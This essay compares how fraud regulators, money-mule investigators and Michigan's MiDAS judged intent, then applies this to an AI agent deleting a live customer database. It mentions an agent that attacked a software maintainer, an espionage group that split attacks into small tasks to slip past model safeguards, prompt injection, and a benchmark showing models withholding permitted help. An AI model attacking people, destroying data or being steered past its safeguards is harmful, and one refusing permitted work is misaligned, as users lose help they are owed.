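A clearer problem is that firms judge claims inconsistently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. Firms identified between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable, and their customers probably don't differ that much. Reviewers evidently judge gross negligence very differently even when a regulator gives them detailed guidance.

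### Money mules and warning letters

Criminals who defraud Americans from abroad often need a money mule, someone in the United States who receives the money and sends it on. Some mules are criminals who open accounts under false identities. Others are victims who think they are helping an online partner, collecting a lottery prize or working from home.

In an article for the National Association of Attorneys General, Jacqueline Blaesi-Freed of the US Department of Justice and Christopher Silvern of the Department of Labor describe a spectrum of money mules, from unwitting to witting to complicit. Unwitting mules don't know they are helping a fraud. The FBI calls mules "witting" if they ignore obvious warning signs or are wilfully blind, and "complicit" if they know their role and take part actively.

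A money mule's awareness of the fraud can grow over time. Someone may begin by believing an online partner's story, then hear increasingly unlikely reasons for each transfer, and finally learn that a bank has closed their account because of fraud. Investigators therefore have to establish what the person knew at the time of each payment. The same question applies to anyone who leaves an agent running, as MJ Rathbun's operator did after the attack on the software maintainer.

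Proving knowledge beyond reasonable doubt takes time, and a mule can go on moving money while investigators collect the evidence. So when a mule appears to be unwitting, agencies often send a letter instead. It usually contains four things:

1. A statement that investigators have reason to believe the person is helping a fraud.
2. A short explanation of how that kind of fraud works.
3. The legal consequences of continuing.
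4. A line for the person to sign, to show that they received it.

An investigator may also interview the person. The agency keeps a copy of the letter where others can find it and watches for new reports from banks. If the transfers continue, the agency can prosecute the person or ask a court to order them to stop.

Investigators can send a warning letter without knowing whether a money mule is innocent or guilty, because it is useful in both cases. An innocent mule learns the fact they were missing and has reason to stop, while a guilty one can no longer claim ignorance because prosecutors can produce the signed letter. Blaesi-Freed and Silvern note that after an earlier warning, the evidence of criminal intent "may already be in hand".

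Letters are by far the most common response to money mules. In one annual campaign, agencies sent about 2,970 letters and charged just over 20 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*. That ratio partly reflects how much easier it is to send a letter than to prove a case, so it doesn't mean that more than 99% of mules are innocent.

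### How many mules stop

Officials are confident that the letters work, though those cited here give no numbers. Blaesi-Freed and Silvern write that the "vast majority" of recipients stop. In an interview with Temin in *Criminal money mules are finding themselves tethered to the hitchin’ post*, Arun Rao of the Department of Justice said that most appear to stop.

According to James Barnacle, then head of the FBI's money laundering unit, the FBI searched three months of banks' suspicious activity reports for the term "money mule" and found 6,000 suspects (Bethencourt, 2019). It narrowed the list to people whom at least five institutions had reported. These people had moved an average of $1.7 million each. Agents visited about 300 of them and asked up to 40 questions about what they knew and how they had become involved. In 2019, 15% were still moving money.

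There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the other 85% stopped because of the visits. Some would have stopped anyway when a bank closed their account or the criminal moved on, and others may have switched to methods that the banks didn't notice. The mules were also unusually active and had met an FBI agent in person, so the figure may not apply to people who only receive a letter.

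An invented example shows how a warning could help investigators separate complicit mules from unwitting ones. Suppose that 240 of the 300 people were unwitting and 60 were complicit. After the visit, 55% of the complicit mules carry on, as do 5% of the unwitting ones, perhaps because they trust an online partner more than the FBI. That makes 33 complicit and 12 unwitting mules, or 45 people, which matches the 15% that Barnacle reported. The complicit share rises from 20% of the original list to 73% (33 ÷ 45) of those who carried on.

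The warning has created a strong new indicator. But 27 complicit mules have also stopped, and investigators can no longer tell them apart from the innocent people who stopped. Stopping after a warning is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the person was innocent before it.

Carrying on after a warning isn't proof of guilt either. A signature shows that someone received the letter, but a scammer posing as a romantic partner may have explained it away. The next offence can also come long after the warning. The Register reported that prosecutors charged a California woman in 2023 with laundering money from fraud victims, after she received a warning letter in 2019. The letter is good evidence that she knew how such schemes worked, but prosecutors would still have to show what she knew about the later payments.

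A firm could copy this method after a near miss. If an agent tries to delete live records and someone stops it, the firm can tell the employee who was using it in writing what happened, explain how to check which database the agent is using, and ask them to confirm that they understand. An honest employee will probably take more care. If a similar deletion follows, a reviewer will have much less reason to believe that the employee had never thought of the risk.

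### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Until 2015, the agency let the software make fraud findings without any human involvement. The software looked for discrepancies between what people reported when they claimed benefits and other records, such as the wages their employers reported.

People the agency had accused later described the process in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. Some claimants never saw the questions, because the agency had sent them to an online account they no longer used. The agency could then demand the money back with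 a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from their wages and tax refunds.

Some discrepancies came from the software's arithmetic. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported them by week. To compare the two, the software could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer correctly reported $6,500. The software would average that to $500 a week, so she appeared to have earned $500 in each week for which she had truthfully reported nothing. It could then wrongly classify her reports as dishonest.

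The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that the MiDAS software had made on its own, and concluded that 93% were wrong. A later review of different cases reversed 47.5% of the findings. Because the cases were different, the lower figure doesn't show that MiDAS improved. Nor does the 93% describe every accusation that Michigan made in those years. Both reviews looked only at people the agency had accused, so they can't measure how much fraud it missed.

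In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### From a mismatch to a motive

To get from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud, an investigator has to establish each of these points:

1. The two records really conflict, and don't just measure different things.
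2. The claimant's version is the wrong one.
3. The mistake led to an overpayment.
4. The claimant knew that the information was false.
5. They gave it in order to get money they weren't entitled to.

MiDAS had evidence for at most the first point, and in the case of the spread-out wages it didn't have even that. A person could have checked the second by phoning the employer and the third by recalculating the award. The fourth and fifth concern the claimant's state of mind, and for those the software had only a multiple-choice answer or no answer.

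The British department also treats a failure to reply as fraud at first, but its staff check again and can call a case inconclusive. The suspicions it records are used in an estimate, and a conviction needs a separate investigation. In Michigan, an unanswered questionnaire could lead directly to a financial penalty.

A firm could make the same mistake with an agent's log. Suppose the employee says they believed the agent was working on a test copy, and the log shows that it was connected to the live database. It would be wrong to conclude that the log contradicts the employee, because anyone with a false belief will describe a situation that doesn't match the records. A reviewer should expect that mismatch in version A. The log would contradict the employee only if it showed that they had learned the truth.

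Vendors face a larger version of this risk. A company that automatically flags accounts whose agents do something their users never mentioned would catch some people with a hidden purpose, along with everyone whose agent had misread an instruction.

### Defaults, and where agents differ

Investigators in all four systems regularly lack enough evidence to tell what someone was thinking, so the outcome depends on the system's default. British banks pay the customer, American agencies send most suspected money mules a letter, and in Michigan the software recorded fraud and the agency imposed a penalty. Changing the default can alter thousands of outcomes even when the facts are the same. A firm should therefore choose its default before an incident, when it doesn't yet know whom the choice will favour.

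The speed of agent incidents limits how much a reviewer can borrow from these cases. Benefit payments and mule transfers usually go on for months, which gives investigators time to warn someone and see what they do. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so the harm may be over before anyone suspects the employee. In that case, a warning helps the reviewer only if someone gave it before the deletion.

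An agent also adds another possible source of error. A claimant fills in the form and a mule makes the transfer, but the employee's agent decided which customers were "old". A reviewer therefore needs a category like "official error" to cover mistakes by the firm, the agent's developer or whoever set up the connection. The British definition of official error is too narrow to copy, because it excludes any error to which someone outside government materially contributed. Several parties contribute to most agent incidents, so it makes more sense to record each one's part than to assign the error to one of them.

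Motive may be more informative in agent cases than in overpayment cases. Everyone who receives an overpayment gains from it, honest or not, so the gain can't help an investigator tell error from fraud. People whose agents cause damage are often harmed by it themselves, so a user who gains from it, as in version C, deserves a closer look.

In Britain, a second official checks every benefit error that reviewers find, and auditors redo a random selection of cases from the beginning. Michigan's agency learned how often MiDAS was wrong only by going back over its findings. A vendor that suspends thousands of accounts can measure its own error rate by regularly giving a random sample of cases to people who don't know what the first reviewer decided. A firm with two or three agent incidents a year has too few cases to do this.

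## What an agent can find out while it is working

A reviewer can only use the evidence the employee left behind. The agent could have gathered more, because it was in contact with the employee before the records were gone. The table shows how each kind of user would probably react to five things the agent could have done. These reactions are predicted from the definitions of the three cases and are not experimental results.

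| What the agent does | Confused user | Careless user | Adversary | How an adversary could pass as one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the consequence in plain words | Is surprised and stops | Confirms without reading, or reads it and stops | Confirms | Acts surprised, stops, and tries again later |
| Asks what the person wants to achieve | Names a goal that the action doesn't serve | Gives a vague answer | Gives a prepared reason | Names a beginner's harmless goal |
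| Offers a safer way to reach the goal | Accepts | Accepts if it takes no extra effort | Finds a reason to refuse | Accepts, then destroys the saved copy |
| Checks authority with someone else | Doesn't mind | Complains about the delay | Objects, or names an accomplice | Agrees, having already misled the person the agent will ask |
| Pauses before an irreversible step | Has time to notice the mistake | Comes back and looks properly, or approves anyway | Presses for speed | Waits patiently |

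### Restating the consequence

An agent can give confused users the fact they are missing by saying plainly what an action will do. "Delete 4,100 rows from crm_prod?" won't help someone who doesn't know that "prod" means the live system. "This will permanently delete 4,100 customers from the live database" would correct the employee's mistake in version A. But the agent has to check what the action will do, not just rephrase the request. Bruno Lemos's test database setting pointed to the live database, so an agent that trusted the setting would have repeated his mistake.

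The restatement also creates evidence. If the person read it, they will find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, just as money mules do after investigators send them warning letters.

People may stop reading approval requests if an agent sends too many. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that confirming trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", though it gives no figures. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they weren't necessarily careless, but a safeguard that relies on approval prompts will be missing from many sessions.

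### Asking about the goal and offering another route

Asking about the user's goal works best when the user is confused. If the employee in version A answers "I'm resetting the test data", the agent can see that deleting live customer records won't achieve this. A careless user may say "just tidying up". The agent learns little from that answer, except that the deletion probably doesn't need to be permanent.

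The question works badly on liars, who can prepare an answer, and Bot-Mod's success with agents that feigned innocence may not carry over to people. Offering a safer alternative is a better test because an adversary gives up more by accepting it. They can still agree to the archive and delete it next week, so the alternative works only if the same person can't easily undo it. Refusing it doesn't prove malice, since a customer may have asked the firm to erase their data, and an archive would keep it.

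### Checking authority and pausing

Asking a second person helps when the user's answer would be unreliable. Suppose a fraudster emails a clerk new bank details for a supplier. The clerk believes the email and will sincerely say yes if the agent asks whether the details are correct. The agent needs to ask the supplier, using contact details the firm already had. For the same reason, it should find the database owner in the firm's directory instead of accepting an address from the employee.

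A pause helps even if the agent learns nothing about the person, because it gives a confused user time to notice a mistake and a colleague time to object. OpenAI suggests using the time before an irreversible step to make a backup or do a dry run, which shows what an action would do without doing it. Someone who can't wait may be an adversary who leaves the firm on Friday or an honest employee with a Friday deadline. Delay can also do harm in an emergency, for instance if an agent has to revoke a stolen password before a thief uses it.

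### Three conversations about the same deletion

Suppose the agent begins all three versions with the same message: "This will permanently delete 4,100 customers from the live database, and 3,200 of them bought something this year. Should I delete them, or archive them for 30 days?"

In version A, the employee writes back, "Live? I thought this was the test copy." The agent offers to cancel, and the employee agrees. The agent has prevented the harm without having to decide whether the employee was honest.

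In version B, the employee types "yes" two seconds later. That doesn't answer a question with two options, so the agent asks again, "Do you want to keep the 3,200 recent customers?" This time the employee reads the question and replies, "Oh, keep those. I only meant closed accounts." An "Approve" button would have accepted the first, automatic answer.

In version C, the employee writes, "Delete them. They're all in the new system." The agent asks for access to the new system so it can check. The employee answers, "You can't have it." The agent suggests asking the database owner, and the employee replies, "She's on leave, and this has to happen today."

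An honest employee with a deadline might say every one of those things, so they don't show that the user is lying. But the agent has learned that a permanent deletion depends on one person's unconfirmed word, which is a good reason to wait for someone else to confirm the request. A cleverer adversary would choose the archive, then start a new session an hour later with a different request. The agent or the firm's software would have to connect the two sessions to notice this.

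### How much a stated purpose changes the answer

The employee in version C relied on plausible reasons. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much models change what they do when honest users give their reasons. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, has 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that they are taking a marketing course.

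For each request, the researchers made a checklist of information that would serve the innocent purpose, with 18 items on average. They measured what share of the items a model supplied. A separate model rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as harmful. They compared four conditions:

1. **First response.** The model sees only the suspicious request.
2. **Purpose stated at once.** The request and its innocent purpose come in a single message.
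3. **Clarification.** Over several messages, the user explains the purpose at least once, asks again in a way that makes it clear, or turns to a related question.
4. **No clarification.** The user only objects, rephrases the request, or writes things like "I see, okay".

The researchers fixed the order of the user's moves in advance and had a language model write them as natural messages. This produced 5,970 conversations across the clarification and no-clarification conditions. For five of the 14 tested models, the table shows the share of the checklist each model supplied, followed by the share of cases with a harmful response.

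| Model | First response | Purpose stated at once | Clarification | No clarification | Harmful: first response | Harmful: with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% | 65.8% |
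| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

The models had useful information that they withheld until the user explained the purpose. Thirteen of the 14 supplied more of it when the user clarified the purpose gradually than when the user stated it in a single message. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which adds up everything a model supplies across a conversation, and the single message got only one response. But conversations without clarification also had several responses and scored much lower, so the explanation itself made a difference.

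The model's responses supplied about 16 percentage points more of the checklist than its average response when the user explained the purpose of the request, and 7 points less when the user objected. An honest user who reacts to a refusal with annoyance therefore gets less help than one who calmly gives a reason.

Clarification also made harmful responses more common in every model, by 4 to 56 percentage points. Some of the increase is probably because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful response. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest.

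Zheng and colleagues assigned every user an innocent purpose, so they didn't test whether models can detect liars. An adversary could type the same sentence about a marketing course, and the model would have no more reason to doubt it. The extra harmful responses suggest what an adversary might gain by doing so. The benchmark also covers requests for information, where the model mostly chooses how much to tell, whereas an agent about to delete something can instead archive it or ask the owner.

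### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 text covers the deleted-records case quite closely. An agent should lean towards asking for confirmation before a potentially costly action in three situations:

- An instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not".
- It is unclear who wrote the instructions, for example because the user pasted in text without reading it carefully.

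In one example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The agent should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails so the user can recover them.

When deciding whether to refuse an ambiguous request that nothing else forbids, however, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to make that decision. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should give the number without asking whether they plan to build one. It should withhold the number if the person says they want to build the bomb.

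An agent may therefore ask about someone's goal to do the job properly, but not to screen them. One argument for this distinction is that a screening question can insult an honest person and may not stop a liar, who can simply give the right answer. OpenAI makes a similar point about political persuasion. If the model tailored arguments to anyone who claimed to be the target, people could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The drawback of not asking screening questions is that the agent has to wait for honest users to explain themselves unprompted, and in the benchmark they got much more help once they had done so.

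The text also forbids an agent to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, or to message a user's colleague on its own initiative to resolve a dispute. An agent that suspected the employee in version C shouldn't simply email their manager. If the firm wants a second person to approve large deletions, it has to build that step into the agent's task.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone wants.

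According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and weigh the risk that context is out of date. If an agent remembers that an employee was working on a test copy last month, it shouldn't assume the employee is still doing so today.

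Two further changes to OpenAI's Model Spec affect careless users. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, rather than treat that prediction as a decision they have already made. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. An instruction like "you respond, dont ask me", which MJ Rathbun's operator sent, might now count as an explicit override.

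Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do. A firm can still protect itself, because instructions from whoever builds the application take priority over the user's. The firm could require confirmation for every large deletion, and the employee could not turn that requirement off by asking.

These documents describe what OpenAI is aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company published the revision, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. In earlier tests against the Model Spec, OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. An agent that usually asks before deleting things can still destroy a database if it fails to ask once.

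### Everyone who might send the same message

Models also have to act on little information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic advises it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most senders mean badly, because those senders could do little harm or the benefits are large.

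If three employees type the same words in the same context, a model has no basis for treating them differently. Its responses may vary by chance, but the variation is unrelated to what the employees want. When the model acts on a guess about one of them, it is in effect setting a policy for everyone who types those words in that context.

Suppose the only choices are to help or refuse. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse the help, *B* the average benefit to each of the others, and *H* the average harm from each misuse. Helping everyone is better than refusing everyone if:

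(1 − p) × B > p × H

If one sender in 1,000 would misuse the help, the model should give it as long as the harm from each misuse is less than 999 times the benefit of each honest use. *H* should include only harm that a refusal would prevent, so it is small if an adversary could easily get the same help elsewhere.

An agent usually has more than two choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 employees at different firms ask an agent to delete lists that include recent customers. Of the employees, 900 have a good reason, 80 are confused or careless, and 20 want to hurt their employer. A wrongful deletion costs $50,000, and a refusal costs an employee with a good reason $200 in extra work.

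| Policy | Result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 100 wrongful deletions | $5,000,000 |
| State the consequence and ask, at $1 each | Stops 70 of the confused or careless, leaving 30 wrongful deletions | $1,501,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 900 employees do extra work | $180,000 |
| Archive for 30 days before deleting, at $5 each | Firms notice and restore all but two of the wrongly deleted lists | $105,000 |

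Asking prevents most of the accidents but none of the sabotage. Archiving is the cheapest policy here, and the agent can adopt it without working out whether an employee is making a mistake or committing sabotage. This result depends on the firms checking their archives. If they restored only half the lists, archiving would cost about $2.5 million, far more than refusing.

One weakness of the argument is that the imagined crowd changes with the setting, since the people who can reach a hospital's internal agent differ from those who use a public chatbot. The crowd also reacts to the policy. If a model helps everyone who mentions a marketing course, more adversaries will mention one, and *p* will rise. Anthropic lets Claude consider reasons it can't verify, on the view that people who lie to get help are partly responsible for what follows, which may be fair but doesn't prevent the harm.

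An adversary can also choose requests that innocent people commonly send, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did by splitting its attacks into small tasks. It would have been better to ask who might send the whole series of requests, but that requires looking across many sessions.

A policy can also be right for a group without being evidence about any one member. In the invented example, 2% of the employees are saboteurs, which justifies keeping an archive but would not give a reviewer grounds to suspect a particular employee who had asked for a deletion.

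### Identity and credentials

A vendor or firm can find out who someone is instead of interpreting their words, for example by checking a passport, an employer, a professional licence, or written permission from a system's owner. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity wider access to its models for defensive security work.

Such checks are useful when the same request could be protective or criminal. The spies who claimed to work for security firms would have had to show that they had a client. Hugging Face's staff, whose requests were blocked while they investigated a break-in, could have proved that they were defending their own systems.

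An identity check changes the crowd in the earlier argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want help with sensitive security work and 100 of them are adversaries. The check keeps out 90 of the adversaries, along with 20% of the honest applicants, who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. The share of adversaries falls from one in 100 to about one in 800, but 1,980 honest people lose access. A real check would probably exclude some students, independent researchers and staff at small organisations. Those who pass must trust the vendor with a record that links their names to sensitive questions.

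Someone other than the owner can also use a verified account, because thieves steal keys and people sell or lend their logins. Even when the owner is using it, a prompt injection can put a stranger's instructions into the session. The agent also may not see the result of the identity check. OpenAI notes that a model inside another company's application can't tell whether a separate user is behind the messages, so the application has to pass that information on.

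A professional credential shows a person's role but not their purpose, so permission for a particular task is more informative. A security tester might show a letter from a bank that names the systems they may attack and the dates, and the agent could refuse to do anything the letter doesn't cover.

An identity check would have achieved almost nothing in the deleted-records case, because in all three versions (A, B and C) the firm knew who the employee was and had given them access to the database. A rule requiring a second employee to approve large deletions would have been more useful, as long as the second employee read the list.

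## Should the response depend on intent?

A rule that a second employee must approve large deletions treats versions A, B and C alike. Once the records are gone, the firm has to decide whether to go on treating the three employees alike. Most people would say no. They would explain the mistake to the employee in version A, correct and perhaps restrict the one in version B, and dismiss or report the one in version C. The argument for such graded responses has four premises:

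1. Mistaken, careless and hostile people deserve different amounts of blame.
2. Different measures will stop them from causing the same harm again.
3. Reviewers can tell them apart well enough.
4. Treating them differently does more good than harm.

Blame and prevention are separate reasons to grade the response by intent, so the argument could hold with only one of them. But it depends on detecting intent accurately, because a firm that sorts users wrongly will punish the wrong people.

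### Differences in blame

The employee in version C wanted the firm to suffer, while the one in version A had no reason to expect any harm. Few people would blame them equally. Luck makes version B harder to judge. Suppose twenty employees approve lists unread one morning, and only one list contains live customers. All twenty behaved the same way, but the firm will probably discipline only the one whose list contained customers. A supporter of graded responses can answer that the firm should correct all twenty, and that its approval logs would let it find them. The size of a loss is therefore a poor measure of carelessness, but carelessness can still deserve more blame than an honest mistake.

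How much people blame someone also depends on the kind of incident. In *Finding Grace in Responses to Adverse Cybersecurity Incidents*, Dupuis, Searle and Renaud (2024) gave 60 people two stories, one of them about a cybersecurity incident, in which an employee unintentionally harmed a colleague and probably the organisation. Participants mostly attributed the cybersecurity incident to the circumstances and favoured leniency. In the other story, they often blamed the employee and wanted punishment. If an agent deletes customer records, one manager might see a security problem and another might see bad work.

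Blame should depend on the risk someone creates as well as their state of mind. A person who carelessly lets an agent adjust hospital equipment may deserve more blame than a prankster who deliberately sends a silly email.

### What prevents a repeat

A clear label on the live database would probably have prevented version A. In version B the employee had the list on the screen and didn't read it, so having the employee choose which recent customers to keep might work better. Neither change would affect version C, because that employee already knew what the list contained.

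Intent still matters even if a single safeguard, such as a 30-day archive, would undo the damage in all three versions. A hostile employee who finds that deletion no longer works can leak the records instead, whereas a mistaken employee has no reason to look for another method. The archive protects the firm only against deletion, so the firm still has to deal with the hostile employee.

The wrong response may also do damage. MITRE warns against treating staff who were mistaken or outsmarted as careless. It thinks that giving them remedial training or reporting them to a supervisor makes them more likely to "feel helpless and quit all security vigilance effort", but it cites no study for this. The closest research is on phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Many employers send harmless imitations to test their staff.

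CREST, a British security research centre, compared three responses in an experiment: a compulsory training course, a brief training message and the loss of a performance payment. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing, which counts against MITRE's claim. But the compulsory course and the lost payment seemed less fair to participants, made them more anxious and increased their mental workload. The course also hurt their work. The brief message had none of these drawbacks. The experiment can't show whether employees who feel unfairly treated stop caring months later.

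The idea that people feel helpless has partial support. In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues questioned 408 employees of a large manufacturer just after they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Those who clicked were more stressed and less confident that they could deal with phishing. However, less confident employees may have been more likely to click in the first place, and the researchers didn't study punishment.

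*Why companies shouldn't shame employees who fall for hacking scams* (Renaud, 2021) describes a survey of people who had caused a security incident at work. Some had managers who yelled at or embarrassed them. One woman's employer forwarded the phishing email to the whole company with her name still on it. Other respondents received support and advice on repairing the damage, and wanted to do better. Renaud argues that shame weakens loyalty and so makes people less careful, but the researchers didn't ask about later misbehaviour because they expected people to hide it. *Shame in Cyber Security* (Renaud, Searle and Dupuis), the academic account of the survey, reports lasting harm to employees' well-being and relationships at work.

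These studies are good reason not to punish honest mistakes harshly, but they don't show that punished employees give up on security. They also provide little support for treating version A differently from version B. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) points out that phishing training combines new knowledge, a reminder and the fear of consequences, and that field studies have produced conflicting results on whether it works. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, mistaken and careless employees may need the same brief message. The case for different measures is much stronger for the saboteur, because the saboteur needs neither knowledge nor a reminder.

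### How sure a firm needs to be

Reviewers often can't tell the three cases apart with confidence, which seems to defeat the argument for grading. But how much confidence they need depends on what they intend to do. Let *p* be the probability that the employee meant the harm. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation, meaning the cost of imposing a response on someone who didn't mean the harm. Let *M* be the cost of a missed adversary, meaning the future harm that the response would have prevented. The response is worthwhile if:

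p × M > (1 − p) × F

This is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The table applies this threshold to four responses, using invented numbers.

| Response | F | M | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove permission to delete records | $500 | $49,500 | 1% |
| Suspend on full pay during an investigation | $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| Dismiss | $150,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| Report to the police as a suspect | $900,000 | $100,000 | 90% |

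*M* excludes the records already lost, since dismissing the employee doesn't restore them. *F* includes the employee's lost wages and reputation, and the mistakes that colleagues will hide after seeing the dismissal.

In the earlier invented example, one indicator raised the probability of malice to 17% and two independent ones raised it to 58%. At 17%, the firm should remove the permission and could justify a paid suspension. Even 58% would fall just short of the threshold for dismissal.

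Each row compares a response with doing nothing. If the firm has already removed the permission, dismissal prevents only another $50,500 of harm at an extra cost of $149,500, so the threshold for dismissal rises from 60% to about 75%. Taking an inexpensive precaution first therefore makes a drastic one harder to justify.

The formula is easy to abuse because the innocent employee bears most of *F*. If the firm counts only its own $20,000 cost of replacing a wrongly dismissed employee, its threshold falls to 17%, which a single indicator would just meet. Many people would also reject the idea that preventing enough harm can justify punishing an innocent person. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means *F* is ten times *M*, nobody should be punished unless *p* is above 91%.

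But missing an adversary can be far worse than losing a database. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company's reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would now refer the same account. The company also discovered a second account by the same person, so the ban had prevented less than it appeared to.

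The case involved a chatbot, but the same reasoning applies to agents. OpenAI set a higher threshold for calling the police than for closing an account, as the formula implies it should. When *M* is several lives, even a low probability can justify a referral. Knowing about the shooting also makes the reviewers' decision look worse than it could have in June 2025.

A lower threshold for referrals means more harmless people will have to explain themselves to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't judge the threshold without knowing how many of those referrals were mistaken.

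### Whether grading does more good than harm

Forgiving mistakes gives a saboteur a reason to claim one, but punishing everyone equally gives honest employees a reason to hide the loss until recovery is impossible. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on the English health service, describes ambulance services where fear of punishment had contributed to poor reporting. Staff said that things improved as they came to feel supported. These are staff impressions rather than a measured effect, but they are consistent with punishment giving people a reason to hide mistakes.

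Facebook makes false excuses less useful by watching what users do after it explains their violation. It tells them why it removed a post and usually restricts their accounts only from the seventh violation (Bickert, 2023, *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*). It still acts immediately on serious violations such as child exploitation. Nearly 80% of users with few violations didn't break the rules again within 60 days, but there was no comparison group, so some of them might have stopped without an explanation. Bickert adds that the earlier system's long blocks made patterns of abuse harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay longer.

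Meta later let first-time offenders on Facebook erase a violation by completing a short lesson. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so in about three months. In a survey attached to the lesson, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over a third said Meta had misunderstood their post. A dishonest user could easily give either answer. Meta can take that risk because it offers the lesson only once in 12 months and never for the most severe violations.

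A firm could respond to an agent's near misses in this way without judging anyone's intent, but it would have to act before seven databases had been deleted.

### The case for ignoring intent

In the deleted-records case, the firm loses the same customers whatever the employee intended. This is the simplest reason to ignore intent, and it is a good one for deciding how much compensation a victim needs. It is a weaker reason when the firm is deciding whom to trust with the database, because the employee in version C is more likely to do further damage.

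Making the response depend on intent would also let adversaries exploit any leniency an agent shows to confused users, because they will pretend to be confused. Unlike a court, an agent can't call witnesses or let an employee appeal to an independent judge, and it may have only seconds to act. If a model tends to mistake nervous or awkward wording for malice, it will repeat that error with everyone who writes that way.

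People have put the idea of ignoring intent into practice in at least two ways. Organisations hold reviews that assign no blame, and OpenAI trains models to judge what they are about to provide instead of who is asking for it.

### Reviews that assign no blame

In a blame-free review, investigators reconstruct what happened and recommend changes without deciding who was at fault. Staff can speak openly because the organisation promises not to use their answers to discipline them. After the deletion, investigators would recommend a clearer label, a better approval screen and an archive, all of which would be worth having in version A, B or C.

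*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and elsewhere, says this approach has long been accepted as the best way to prevent harm, but finds that blame persists in some settings. It links a "restorative just culture", which concentrates on learning and repair, with more incident reporting and lower mortality. This is only an association, and well-run hospitals may have both such a culture and better results.

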